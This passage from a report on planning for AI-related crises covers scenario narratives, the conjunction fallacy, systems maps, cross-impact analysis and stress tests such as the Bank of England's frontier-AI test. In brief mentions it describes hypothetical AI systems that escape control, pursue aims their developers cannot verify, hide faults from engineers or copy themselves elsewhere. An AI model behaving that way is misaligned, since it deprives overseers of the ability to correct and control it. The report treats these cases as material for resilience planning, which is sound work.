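Cost pressure is harder to classify, because firms might have kept their trained staff without it. It acts through the core links but is not one itself. The test leaves the other links in place, and staff could also have left because the work was dull or because nobody expected to need them. Cost pressure may still be the best place to intervene, because it makes several links more likely at once. Scenario writers should therefore keep a list of the factors they remove, which can later go into a systems map.

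The test can also wrongly reject something important. Suppose the backups share the fault and, separately, an expired licence prevents anyone from switching them on. If the author deletes either problem, the other still keeps the backups from working, so neither passes the test alone, even though the crisis depends on the backups failing. The author can fix this by merging the two into a single link, "no backup works", and testing that.

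### Why detail misleads

Each uncertain detail makes a crisis narrative less likely, just as uncertain scores did for the British scenarios. If each of the six links in the payments crisis has a 0.5 chance of occurring, given the links before it, the chance that all six occur is about 1.6%. If the four extra details from the early draft each have a 0.8 chance, the chance of the longer story is 0.64%. A plan that worked only when all four details were true would fail in 59% of the cases where the six links occurred.

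Someone could also misuse this arithmetic by splitting each of the six links into two steps and giving every step a 0.5 chance, to get 0.02%. But splitting a link does not make it less likely. If the link has a 0.5 chance and its two steps are equally likely, each step must have a chance of about 0.71. A long list of steps with modest probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a crisis is unlikely.

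People tend to find a story more likely when it includes more detail, even though added detail cannot make it more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

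Expertise gave little protection. Doctors made the same error in an average of 91% of direct comparisons when they judged which symptoms a patient was likely to have. Training in statistics helped more. Only 36% of graduate students with such training gave the wrong answer on one version of the Linda question.

Another of their experiments is closer to crisis planning. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that this complete suspension would also occur that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate for the more detailed scenario was over three times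 as high, even though it was only one way the suspension could happen.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge whether a cause would produce an effect than whether both will occur. An invasion of Poland would probably have led to a diplomatic crisis, so a story containing both events seemed likely.

Some psychologists argue that participants were interpreting the words sensibly, since "bank teller" may seem to mean one who is not a feminist when it appears next to "feminist bank teller". That objection has some force against the Linda question, though Tversky and Kahneman tested rewordings and still found many errors. It is much weaker against the Istanbul experiment, because no one saw both versions.

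But the Istanbul experiment does not show which group's estimate was further from the truth. The analysts who saw only the suspension may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. A detailed story can correct an estimate that was too low as well as inflate one that was about right.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested whether imagining scenarios improves experts' forecasts. Econlib (2006) summarises the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts considered different ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

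The exercise did the most harm to subject specialists who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here hedgehogs were less affected because they readily dismissed strange possibilities. This is awkward for AI crisis planners, because open-minded specialists are the obvious people to invite.

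*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found a similar problem in experts' judgments about history. The more effort experts put into imagining how the past could have gone differently, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many alternatives.

These results are a good reason not to treat a scenario workshop as a source of probabilities, but they are weaker evidence that holding one is a mistake. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. If Tetlock had chosen a country that did break up, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts.

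Simple changes to a question can reduce the conjunction fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages in a survey question about men over 55 and heart attacks, 65% made the error. The rate fell to 25% when the researchers asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Planners could borrow both ideas by imagining 1,000 versions of next year and counting those with a faulty update before counting those with the whole crisis.

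Vivid stories can also distort priorities even when nobody estimates a probability. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. In the payments example, ministers preoccupied with faulty updates might order firms to delay all updates, which would leave known security holes open for longer.

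To limit this danger, Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which scenario writers avoid heroic assumptions about technology and keep to what organisations could realistically do. The advice about organisations is sensible, since few governments or companies adopt a new system quickly and perfectly. But the advice about technology is risky for AI itself, because one of their examples of a heroic assumption is a machine learning method that does not yet exist. A writer who had followed this strictly in 2020 could have excluded much of the progress since then.

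### What detail is good for

Despite these dangers, a concrete story can reveal problems that a general description misses. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It revealed that hospitals lacked spare capacity, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that policymakers did not understand biological attacks well. These weaknesses would also have mattered in many real epidemics.

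The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then speeds up AI research. By 2027, it is using a system called Agent-4 that makes its research 50 times faster, but it does not know whether the system shares its aims. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one ending, the race continues and AI destroys humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

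Several newspapers treated the story as a confident prediction about 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was only the most likely single year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would match top experts at almost all mental tasks by 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland thought there was an even chance by 2031. Both therefore thought it probably wouldn't happen by the end of 2027.

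*AI 2027* had mentioned this uncertainty several times, so a warning inside a vivid story seems to offer limited protection. The newspapers also exaggerated how much the team had changed its mind, because they compared the old most likely year with new dates of a different kind. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's even-chance date had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. Critics had attacked the forecasting model behind the scenario, and corrections to that model were one reason Lifland changed his date.

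One advantage of a detailed story is that people can check it. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario had done well on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones. It had wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, and it had overestimated how secure the leading American companies would be. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in a particular public survey.

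The team assessed its own work, and the overall figure depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. Even so, nobody could assess a general warning that AI will advance quickly even this well. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who missed the date could take that scenario for a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That judgement is not independent, because the blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*.

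Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that fiction is a dangerous guide because fiction writers are not trying to represent reality correctly, whereas his team relied on research and on extending existing trends. Research can make each step of a story more likely, but adding steps still lowers the probability of the whole story. Accurate forecasts about coding in 2026 also provide little evidence about whether an AI system would later escape control.

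A short chain of events can also be easy to check if each step is precise. A regulator could find out today how many payment firms depend on the same model and how many employees could process payments by hand, but it would learn nothing useful from personal details such as where the minister spends Christmas.

### Scenario scrutiny

The same team, the AI Futures Project, uses detailed stories to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, describes trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where the story runs into difficulty. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone has an obvious reason to behave differently.

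The team found a flaw in its own plans this way. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI overtook the best programmers. While writing it, the team realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities as a result.

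The team also tested a law on AI companies' liability in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has to choose between using a system it does not trust and losing its lead to a rival. The threat of lawsuits would probably make little difference to that choice. Supporters could reply that liability is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and the team accepts that this may be true. The team recommends testing policies against several stories, because a policy can fail in one and still be worthwhile, or succeed only because the story suits it.

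A story in which a policy succeeds also doesn't show that anyone will adopt it. The team's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out a way to delay AI that far exceeds human ability. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to follow the plan by the time he recorded Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers of a long scenario often cannot tell which details are essential and may argue about minor ones. It suggests footnotes and supplementary material. Marking the core causal chain would probably help more, because critics could then see which objections threaten the conclusion. For example, a different date for the payments crisis would change little, but the scenario would fail if the backups used a different model.

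The payments crisis also has a gap. The supplier could presumably restore the old version of its model on the first day, so the author needs to explain why wages and benefits go unpaid for ten. Perhaps the agents have already marked millions of accounts as fraudulent, and staff must clear each one by hand. This detail belongs in the core, as part of the link about ten days without pay, because without it most people would have their money by the second day.

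Suppose a minister then proposes emergency cash payments. Officials would need to know who was owed money and how much, but those records might be in the system that had just failed. The plan could still work if benefits offices kept a recent copy that staff could read without the agents. An author who writes only a six-link summary is unlikely to notice that requirement, so it makes sense to write the longer story first, then cut it down and give officials the core chain along with any such requirements.

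## How do the details left out of a narrative become a systems map?

In a two-stage design, the author first records the contextual factors cut from each crisis narrative in a factor register, a single list for all the narratives in a project. A team later turns the register into a systems map by drawing an arrow wherever one factor affects another.

Leaving these details out keeps each narrative short enough for people to judge. A minister can read six links and point to the doubtful one, but few people could do so if every sentence also described cost pressure, public trust and the use of cash. These factors fit better on a map because they often act in several places at once, as cost pressure does.

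No published AI project appears to complete both stages, but several have done part of the work. Mengesha and colleagues vary their crisis scenarios along six axes, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether few or many people have access to the AI. They use three axes for each kind of crisis, and intent and access both appear in three of the four kinds, which is the sort of overlap a register would reveal. But each axis has only two values, and the axes aren't meant to show how one factor affects another.

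*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contains a table, close to a factor register, for engineers who use system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding how the controls on a system could fail. For each way an AI system could cause a loss, the engineer records the hazard, the control action, the types of causal factor and the relevant features of the AI. The table is better suited to studying one system than to studying a set of crises that affect a whole society.

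*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues for the second stage. It recommends mapping the actors, incentives and feedback loops around AI instead of sorting AI systems into fixed risk categories. The aim is to find places where a small intervention would have a large effect.

### From a list to a map

The first task is to word every factor as something that can rise or fall. Even the four details that the author deleted from the payments crisis can each suggest a factor:

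| Detail in the early draft | Factor in the register |
|---|---|
| The supplier had lost its chief engineer | Experience of the supplier's engineers |
| The update came out just before Christmas | Number of staff on leave |
| The minister was abroad | Time ministers take to approve emergency measures |
| A false rumour blamed foreign hackers | Public trust in the payment system |

In *Systems Mapping*, a guide to the main methods, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022) warn against vague factors such as "technology", which can mean many things. They also suggest adding a factor when the effect of one thing on another is unclear. For example, automation could make payments more or less reliable. The team can resolve this by mapping everyday errors, which automation may reduce, separately from the length of a major outage, which it may increase.

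Next, the team merges factors that appear in several narratives under different names, and draws the arrows. A plus sign means two factors move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A minus sign can mark a welcome effect, such as failover testing shortening outages, though people often take it to mean something bad.

The team should also note the evidence for each arrow and how confident it is in that link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why one body of evidence cannot support a whole chain. Research on accidents and infrastructure shows that local failures can spread, but not that a failure involving AI would cause extinction or prevent recovery. Similarly, proof that outages last longer without trained staff would not show that those outages cause hunger.

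Here is a map of the payments crisis in the form of a table. The confidence levels are invented.

| From | To | Sign | Evidence that would help | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost pressure | Automation | + | Firms' investment plans | High |
| Cost pressure | Firms sharing one supplier | + | Prices and market shares | Medium |
| Cost pressure | Failover testing | − | Test records before and after budget cuts | Medium |
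| Automation | Staff who can work by hand | − | Staffing and training records | High |
| Staff who can work by hand | Automation | − | Interviews with managers | Low |
| Staff who can work by hand | Length of outage | − | Timed drills | High |
| Failover testing | Length of outage | − | Records of past outages | Medium |
| Length of outage | Failover testing | + | Firms' behaviour after past outages | Medium |
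| Length of outage | Public trust | − | Surveys after past outages | Medium |
| Public trust | Cash withdrawals | − | Data from past bank runs | High |
| Cash withdrawals | Public trust | − | Surveys during past bank runs | Medium |
| Length of outage | Households without food | + | Data on savings and spending | High |
| Firms sharing one supplier | Households without food | + | Number of people each firm pays | High |
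| Household savings | Households without food | − | Household surveys | High |
| Cash use | Households without food | − | Surveys of cash kept at home | Low |

The sign of an indirect effect is the product of the signs along its route. Cost pressure increases automation, automation reduces the number of trained staff, and having fewer trained staff makes outages longer. The route has two minus signs, which cancel out, so cost pressure makes outages longer.

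### Loops, and what to do with them

Automation and trained staff form a loop. When firms automate more payments, they keep fewer people who can process them by hand, so they have to pass more of the work to AI agents. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, or none, and balancing if it has an odd number.

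The run on cash machines is another reinforcing loop, between public trust and cash withdrawals. Outages and failover testing form a balancing loop. After a long outage, firms test their backups more often, which shortens the next outage, but after some quiet years they lose interest. That could explain why nobody in the payments crisis had noticed that the backups shared the fault.

The length of the outage has five arrows, more than any other factor on the map, but a government cannot directly control it. Requiring firms to keep a minimum number of trained staff is within a government's power and would also weaken the loop with automation, even though staffing has only three arrows. The number of arrows is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene unless the team also records who controls each factor.

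The team then goes back to the narratives. Suppose someone points out that frightened people would also empty the shops. The team would need to add an arrow from low public trust to households without food, showing a second route to the harm that could affect even people with savings. The author would then have to run the deletion test again, since a lack of savings might no longer belong in the core causal chain.

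The map can also help identify a new crisis. A convincing fake news report, rather than a faulty update, could start the loop between trust and withdrawals and cause a rush for cash while every payment system was working normally. That scenario deserves its own narrative.

### Adding a long power cut

Suppose the second narrative in the project describes a cyber attack that cuts power to a large region for ten days. Several of its factors resemble those in the payments crisis, but the team should not merge all of them.

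| Factor | In the payments crisis | In the power cut | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash use | People can spend cash while they wait for wages | Shops cannot take cards | Merge |
| Household savings | Money in a bank account is enough | Only cash at home is useful | Split into two factors |
| Staff who can work by hand | Clerks process payments | Engineers operate substations | Keep apart, but link both to automation |
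| Firms sharing one supplier | Payment firms use its AI model | Grid operators use the same model | Merge |

Merging household savings into a single category would have hidden an important difference. More cash at home would help in both crises, but a policy that encouraged people to save in banks would help in only one.

The shared supplier matters even more, because one faulty update could now cause both crises at once. Suppose each crisis has a 1-in-200 chance in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 40,000, but if a fifth of payment failures come from updates that also disable the grid, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Neither separate narratives nor a risk register that scores only single events would reveal this.

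### A three-factor cross-impact table

A signed arrow does not show the net effect when several influences act on the same factor, but cross-impact balance analysis can help estimate it. Experts give each factor a few possible states, then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For any combination of states, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the selected states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than its selected one.

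In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of factor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the score that zᵢ gives to state l of factor j. The combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, illustrates the method with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each person can agree with a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Of the 243 possible combinations, only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal indirect effects that are hard to see in a list of direct influences.

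This invented table covers three factors from the payments crisis:

| Influence of | Automation: high | Automation: low | Trained staff: many | Trained staff: few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost pressure: strong | +3 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Cost pressure: weak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automation: high | | | −2 | +2 |
| Automation: low | | | +2 | −2 |
| Trained staff: many | −2 | +2 | | |
| Trained staff: few | +2 | −2 | | |

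Cost pressure comes from outside, so neither of the other factors affects it. Suppose a firm has low automation, many trained staff and strong cost pressure. High automation receives +3 from cost pressure and −2 from the trained staff, a total of +1. Low automation receives −3 and +2, a total of −1. High automation scores higher, so the combination is inconsistent and the firm will tend to automate. Once it has, "few trained staff" scores +3 and "many" scores −3, so the firm also loses its trained staff.

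Three of the eight combinations are consistent:

- strong cost pressure, high automation and few trained staff
- weak cost pressure, high automation and few trained staff
- weak cost pressure, low automation and many trained staff

When cost pressure eases, the firm does not go back to its old state, because high automation and few trained staff still support each other, each with a score of +2. A government that wanted the trained staff back would have to do more than ease cost pressure.

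The result depends heavily on the scores. If the experts gave the effect of strong cost pressure on automation a 2 instead of a 3, the two automation scores for the original firm would tie at zero. Ties count as consistent, so the firm could keep its staff even under strong pressure. Analysts should therefore vary doubtful scores and check which conclusions still hold.

The method is also designed to find stable states, but a crisis may be a short period in which the system is far from stable. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends the method to cover such periods. One measure is the gap between the scores of a factor's actual state and its best alternative, which is −2 for automation in the firm above. Ross also adds sudden shocks and randomly varies the influence table to find outcomes that are rare under the experts' central scores but plausible if those scores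 are wrong. He considers the results structured expert judgement and warns against treating them as forecasts from a tested model.

### What the other tools add

A causal loop diagram uses signed arrows, like the map of the payments crisis, but its author builds it around a few central loops. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn suggest starting with no more than about twenty factors. The diagram gives a good idea of whether a change is likely to grow or die away. It is less useful if loops are unimportant, and it gives the researcher a lot of power, because the researcher usually decides which loops are central.

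Barbrook-Johnson and Penn developed participatory systems mapping, in which the people who know or depend on a system draw the map. These maps often have 50 to 100 factors. Participants mark which factors they care about, which are vulnerable and who controls them, then extract smaller maps to answer particular questions. The method suits a register of factors compiled from many narratives, but the maps don't show how the system changes over time.

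A fuzzy cognitive map puts a number on each arrow, usually between −1 and 1. Suppose strong cost pressure raises automation by 0.5, automation affects trained staff by −0.8, and trained staff affect automation by −0.5. If A is the final rise in automation, then A = 0.5 + (−0.5)(−0.8)A = 0.5 + 0.4A, so A is about 0.83. The loop increases the original effect by two-thirds. If the two numbers in the loop multiplied to 1 or more, the calculated rise in automation would grow without limit.

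Such numbers are only useful for comparing factors, and the steps of the calculation do not stand for months or years. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn also point out that some researchers use a number such as 0.5 for the strength of an effect, while others use it for how certain they are that the effect exists. A team that mixed the two could mistake a weak effect for a doubtful one.

A Bayesian network is the only one of these tools designed to produce probabilities. For each factor, experts estimate the chance of each state given the states of the factors that affect it. If a long outage depends on whether there is a faulty update, the backups work and enough staff can take over, the experts need eight estimates, one for each combination. With ten yes-or-no causes, they would need 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so the team would have to leave out the loop between automation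 and staff or spread it over several time periods.

| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Whether loops strengthen or resist a change | How large or likely the change is |
| Participatory systems map | Many factors, who controls them and where people disagree | Change over time |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Which factors change most, relative to one another | Real quantities, dates or probabilities |
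| Cross-impact balance analysis | Which combinations of states support themselves | How likely each combination is |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities, and how new evidence changes them | Loops, unless the team spreads them over time |

A participatory map is probably the best starting point for the two-stage design because it can hold the whole register. The team can then use another tool on the few factors that matter most to a decision.

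### Maps of AI progress and risk

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), which first appeared in 2021, contains one of the earliest causal maps about AI. To get early warnings of major advances, Cremer and Whittlestone started from interviews with 25 experts, who had described what stopped the AI of the time from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They turned each limitation into a milestone and drew arrows between milestones that seemed to depend on one another. They called the milestones that opened the way to many others "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

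They tentatively proposed three canaries: representing separate features of the world flexibly, storing and reusing memories, and reasoning about things that can't be seen directly. They expected the first to make several abilities possible, including grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI models have since become very good at both, so researchers could now test whether the arrows linking the first canary to those two abilities were right.

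Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows without the experts and offered the map only as an illustration. They acknowledged that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and that a correct one could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. They thought these risks worth taking because otherwise each person would rely on a private map that nobody else could criticise.

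Their map covers progress in AI, but a crisis planner also needs to map the society around it, and work on structural risk is useful for this. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses the term for dangers that arise from how AI interacts with incentives, power and institutions. It separates social conditions that make AI more dangerous, AI systems that make society more dangerous, and harmful feedback loops between the two. For example, competition between companies can lead one to release a system before testing it properly, and the system's new abilities can then intensify the competition.

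Kilian admits that his categories have a chicken-and-egg problem, since each effect can become the cause of another. This matters less on a systems map, where the team can draw arrows in both directions without deciding which effect came first. Competition between companies would belong in the register for several crises, because early release could lead to an accident, a theft or a loss of control.

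In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend causal mapping to companies trying to build human-level AI, and more cautiously encourage them to try cross-impact analysis. They list a few earlier uses of both, including a causal map of feedback loops in AI regulation and a cross-impact study of possible AI futures. They also advise companies to combine several techniques, which supports using narratives and maps together.

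### Language models as map-makers

Mapping takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have begun using language models for parts of it. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants start from one change and repeatedly ask what would happen next. The participants were six AI agents that ran on the same model but had different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. They traced three rounds of consequences for four products, including a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying.

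The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After the model removed benefits and duplicates, 27 distinct risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. As a check, three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences themselves, and the agents identified all 25 that the researchers considered risks.

The team then asked 170 professionals to rate the agents' risks and another 120 to rate risks suggested by people. None of the raters knew which risks came from AI. The professionals considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society, while seven senior specialists put the figure at about 75%. Among risks suggested by people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43% in most groups, although it reached 100% in one. But raters judged the human suggestions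 more likely and more harmful.

The senior specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. The specialists rejected some of the agents' risks, such as "changes in family values", as too vague, and others as true of any AI product. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply a wide range of ideas and people should judge them.

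That seems a reasonable way to fill a factor register, but the ratings measure how convincing a risk sounds, not whether it will happen. The exercise also doesn't produce a systems map, because each agent worked outwards from the product without seeing the others' answers. The results are separate chains that someone would still have to connect and check for loops.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, went further and had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, fill in a whole cross-impact table. The model played all five experts in a debate about Germany's energy transition, and the experts had to agree on every score. The table covered 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores. The experts also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, which determined how much the score varied across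 10,000 simulated runs.

Few human panels would have the patience for this. The method also leaves a record of more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score. But Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so there is no evidence that real experts would have given similar scores. The five simulated experts may also make the same mistakes, because they all come from one model. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for the experts, which might reduce this problem but would not remove it if the models were trained on much the same text.

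For now, planners should probably treat an arrow from a language model as a suggestion. Like an arrow from a human participant, it can go on the map once someone has found evidence for it.

### Objections to systems maps

The most common complaint about systems maps is that nobody can read them. The British government's 2007 map of the causes of obesity was influential, but critics still use it as an example of a "horrendogram", a diagram so complicated that it makes a problem seem hopeless. One remedy is to show people only the part of the map that bears on their decision. An official considering a staffing rule could begin with the factors one arrow away from "trained staff", which are automation and the length of an outage.

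A small extract can mislead too. This one leaves out cost pressure, which is two arrows away and pushes firms into the loop. The team should therefore keep the full map and check each extract against it. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn also suggest spending about half of a project's resources on design and communication. That would surprise many analysts, but it is sensible if nobody would use the map otherwise.

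Another objection is that a map depends on who draws it. A group of payment engineers might draw ten arrows around the backup systems and forget that some households have no savings. The backups would then look like the most important part of the crisis only because the engineers knew most about them.

Teams can invite people who would suffer in the crisis, mark disagreements on the map, and ask separate groups to draw their own maps before comparing them. If two groups independently draw the same loop, that is some evidence it exists, though they may agree only because they read the same reports. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that a large and varied group may draw a better map but is harder to manage, so teams will be tempted to choose a smaller group.

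The lack of probabilities is a more serious limitation for anyone dividing a budget. Counting consistent combinations or simulated runs does not provide them. Three consistent combinations out of eight do not amount to a probability of three-eighths, and Ross makes the same point about the share of runs that end in a particular state. He also cites a criticism by Salo and colleagues that cross-impact methods without probabilities may not give cautious estimates of risk, and that the methods' consistency rules can leave very few scenarios or none.

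Even without probabilities, a map can show which weaknesses several crises share. Keeping more cash at home would help in both the payments crisis and the power cut, however likely each is. Officials can also use a map to decide which probabilities to ask experts for. In this example, they should ask how likely one faulty update is to disable both payments and power, a question they might have missed if they had read only the two narratives.

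## What does a red-team-style stress test find that a written scenario does not?

In a crisis narrative, the author decides whether each barrier holds. In the payments crisis, too few staff can do the work by hand because the author wrote it that way. A stress test checks that assumption by counting the staff and timing them at work, or by putting officials in a room and giving them the news in the order they would really receive it. The order matters because the people who have to respond, unlike the author, don't know from the start what has gone wrong.

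### Four kinds of test

A quantitative stress test calculates whether an institution would withstand a specified shock. Suppose the faulty update leads the AI agents to freeze two million accounts, and the payment firms have 600 trained clerks who can each clear 40 accounts a day (these figures are invented). The clerks would clear 24,000 accounts a day and take about 83 days to finish, rather than the ten days given in the narrative. To finish in ten days, the firms would need 5,000 clerks.

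In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and asks what would cause it. Suppose households start to go hungry after five days without money. The clerks can clear 600 × 40 × 5 = 120,000 accounts in that time, so any fault that freezes more than that could leave some people without food. That is only 6% of the two million accounts frozen in the narrative. Ministers who considered the larger failure and judged it unlikely would have overlooked smaller faults that are probably much more common. British regulators require banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests, starting from the point at which the business could no longer carry on.

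In a tabletop exercise, the organisers reveal a crisis in stages, and participants talk through what they would do in their roles. These exercises don't measure anything well, but they are good at exposing confusion. For example, the benefits office might expect the finance ministry to approve emergency cash payments while the ministry waits for the office to provide a list of names.

A red team can also attack a plan directly. If the government intends to send cash to post offices by van, the red team might work out how to claim the money twice, or point out that the drivers are paid through the system that has failed.

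People who red-team an AI model look for ways to make it misbehave, whereas these four methods test the people and institutions that would have to cope if it did.

### How severe is "severe but plausible"?

Financial regulators usually want a scenario that is "severe but plausible": bad enough to strain firms that look healthy, but credible enough for their directors to act on the results. For an economic shock, regulators can base the severity on history, by making a recession at least as deep as the worst on record, or on probability. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years.

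*Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes a scenario in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and British output collapses. This is extreme, but economists have seen trade shocks, high inflation and deep recessions before, so they have some idea of how severe to make the scenario.

Neither approach works well for an AI crisis, which has no history and no agreed probability. Planners can instead define the scenario's severity by its effect, such as a payment service stopping for ten days, and choose the cause afterwards.

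The cause still matters for some parts of the response. A bank that rehearses a ten-day outage will probably assume that its AI system works normally afterwards, so the bank would learn nothing about handling a system that had hidden its faults from the engineers or copied itself elsewhere.

The word "plausible" also carries the same danger as the filtering step in scenario planning, because directors may reject events they have never seen. Regulators have started to ask for more severe scenarios. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked financial institutions and technology suppliers to prepare for several firms, or a technology they share, failing at once. Bailey was writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries.

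### The Bank of England's AI stress test

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks driven by AI. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach.

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the accusation and agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate one for AI. She said the Bank would analyse a range of ways AI could affect the economy and markets, so that its existing stress tests could account for them. The Bank was also working to include AI scenarios in its tests of how the financial sector copes with cyber attacks and outages. An industry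 group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

Breeden did not think firms were yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, though she expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. One worry was that AI trading agents might "herd", all reacting to a shock in the same way and making it worse. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when this would happen.

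A simple model shows why the similarity of the agents matters. If each fall in prices prompts sales that cause a further fall c times as large, an initial fall of s grows to s + cs + c²s + …, which adds up to s/(1 − c) as long as c is below 1. If the agents react in different ways, some will buy while others sell, and c might be 0.2. A 2% fall would then grow to 2.5%. If nearly all of them sell, c might be 0.8, and the same 2% fall would grow to 10%.

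A scenario writer can simply state that prices fall by 10%. A simulation can show how similar the agents have to be before that happens, and whether changing their instructions would prevent it. But the simulated agents have to behave like the ones firms will use, which is hard to ensure when firms can switch to a new model every few months.

By October, Bank of England officials were discussing a test of AI turmoil across the whole financial system, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). They had other options and had not decided. The Bank's current system-wide exercise already includes a deep global recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. That scenario covers AI falling short of investors' expectations, but not AI acting dangerously.

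The Bank of England announced a more direct test in November. Its Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more sophisticated AI agents and downloadable models were making cyber attacks and outages a more prominent threat to financial stability. Recent incidents had also shown how hard agents were to control, individually and in groups.

The Bank will therefore include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 operational resilience test. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 will test how the authorities coordinate when several AI incidents happen at once. Firms seem to share the Bank's concern. In a survey by the two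 regulators, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

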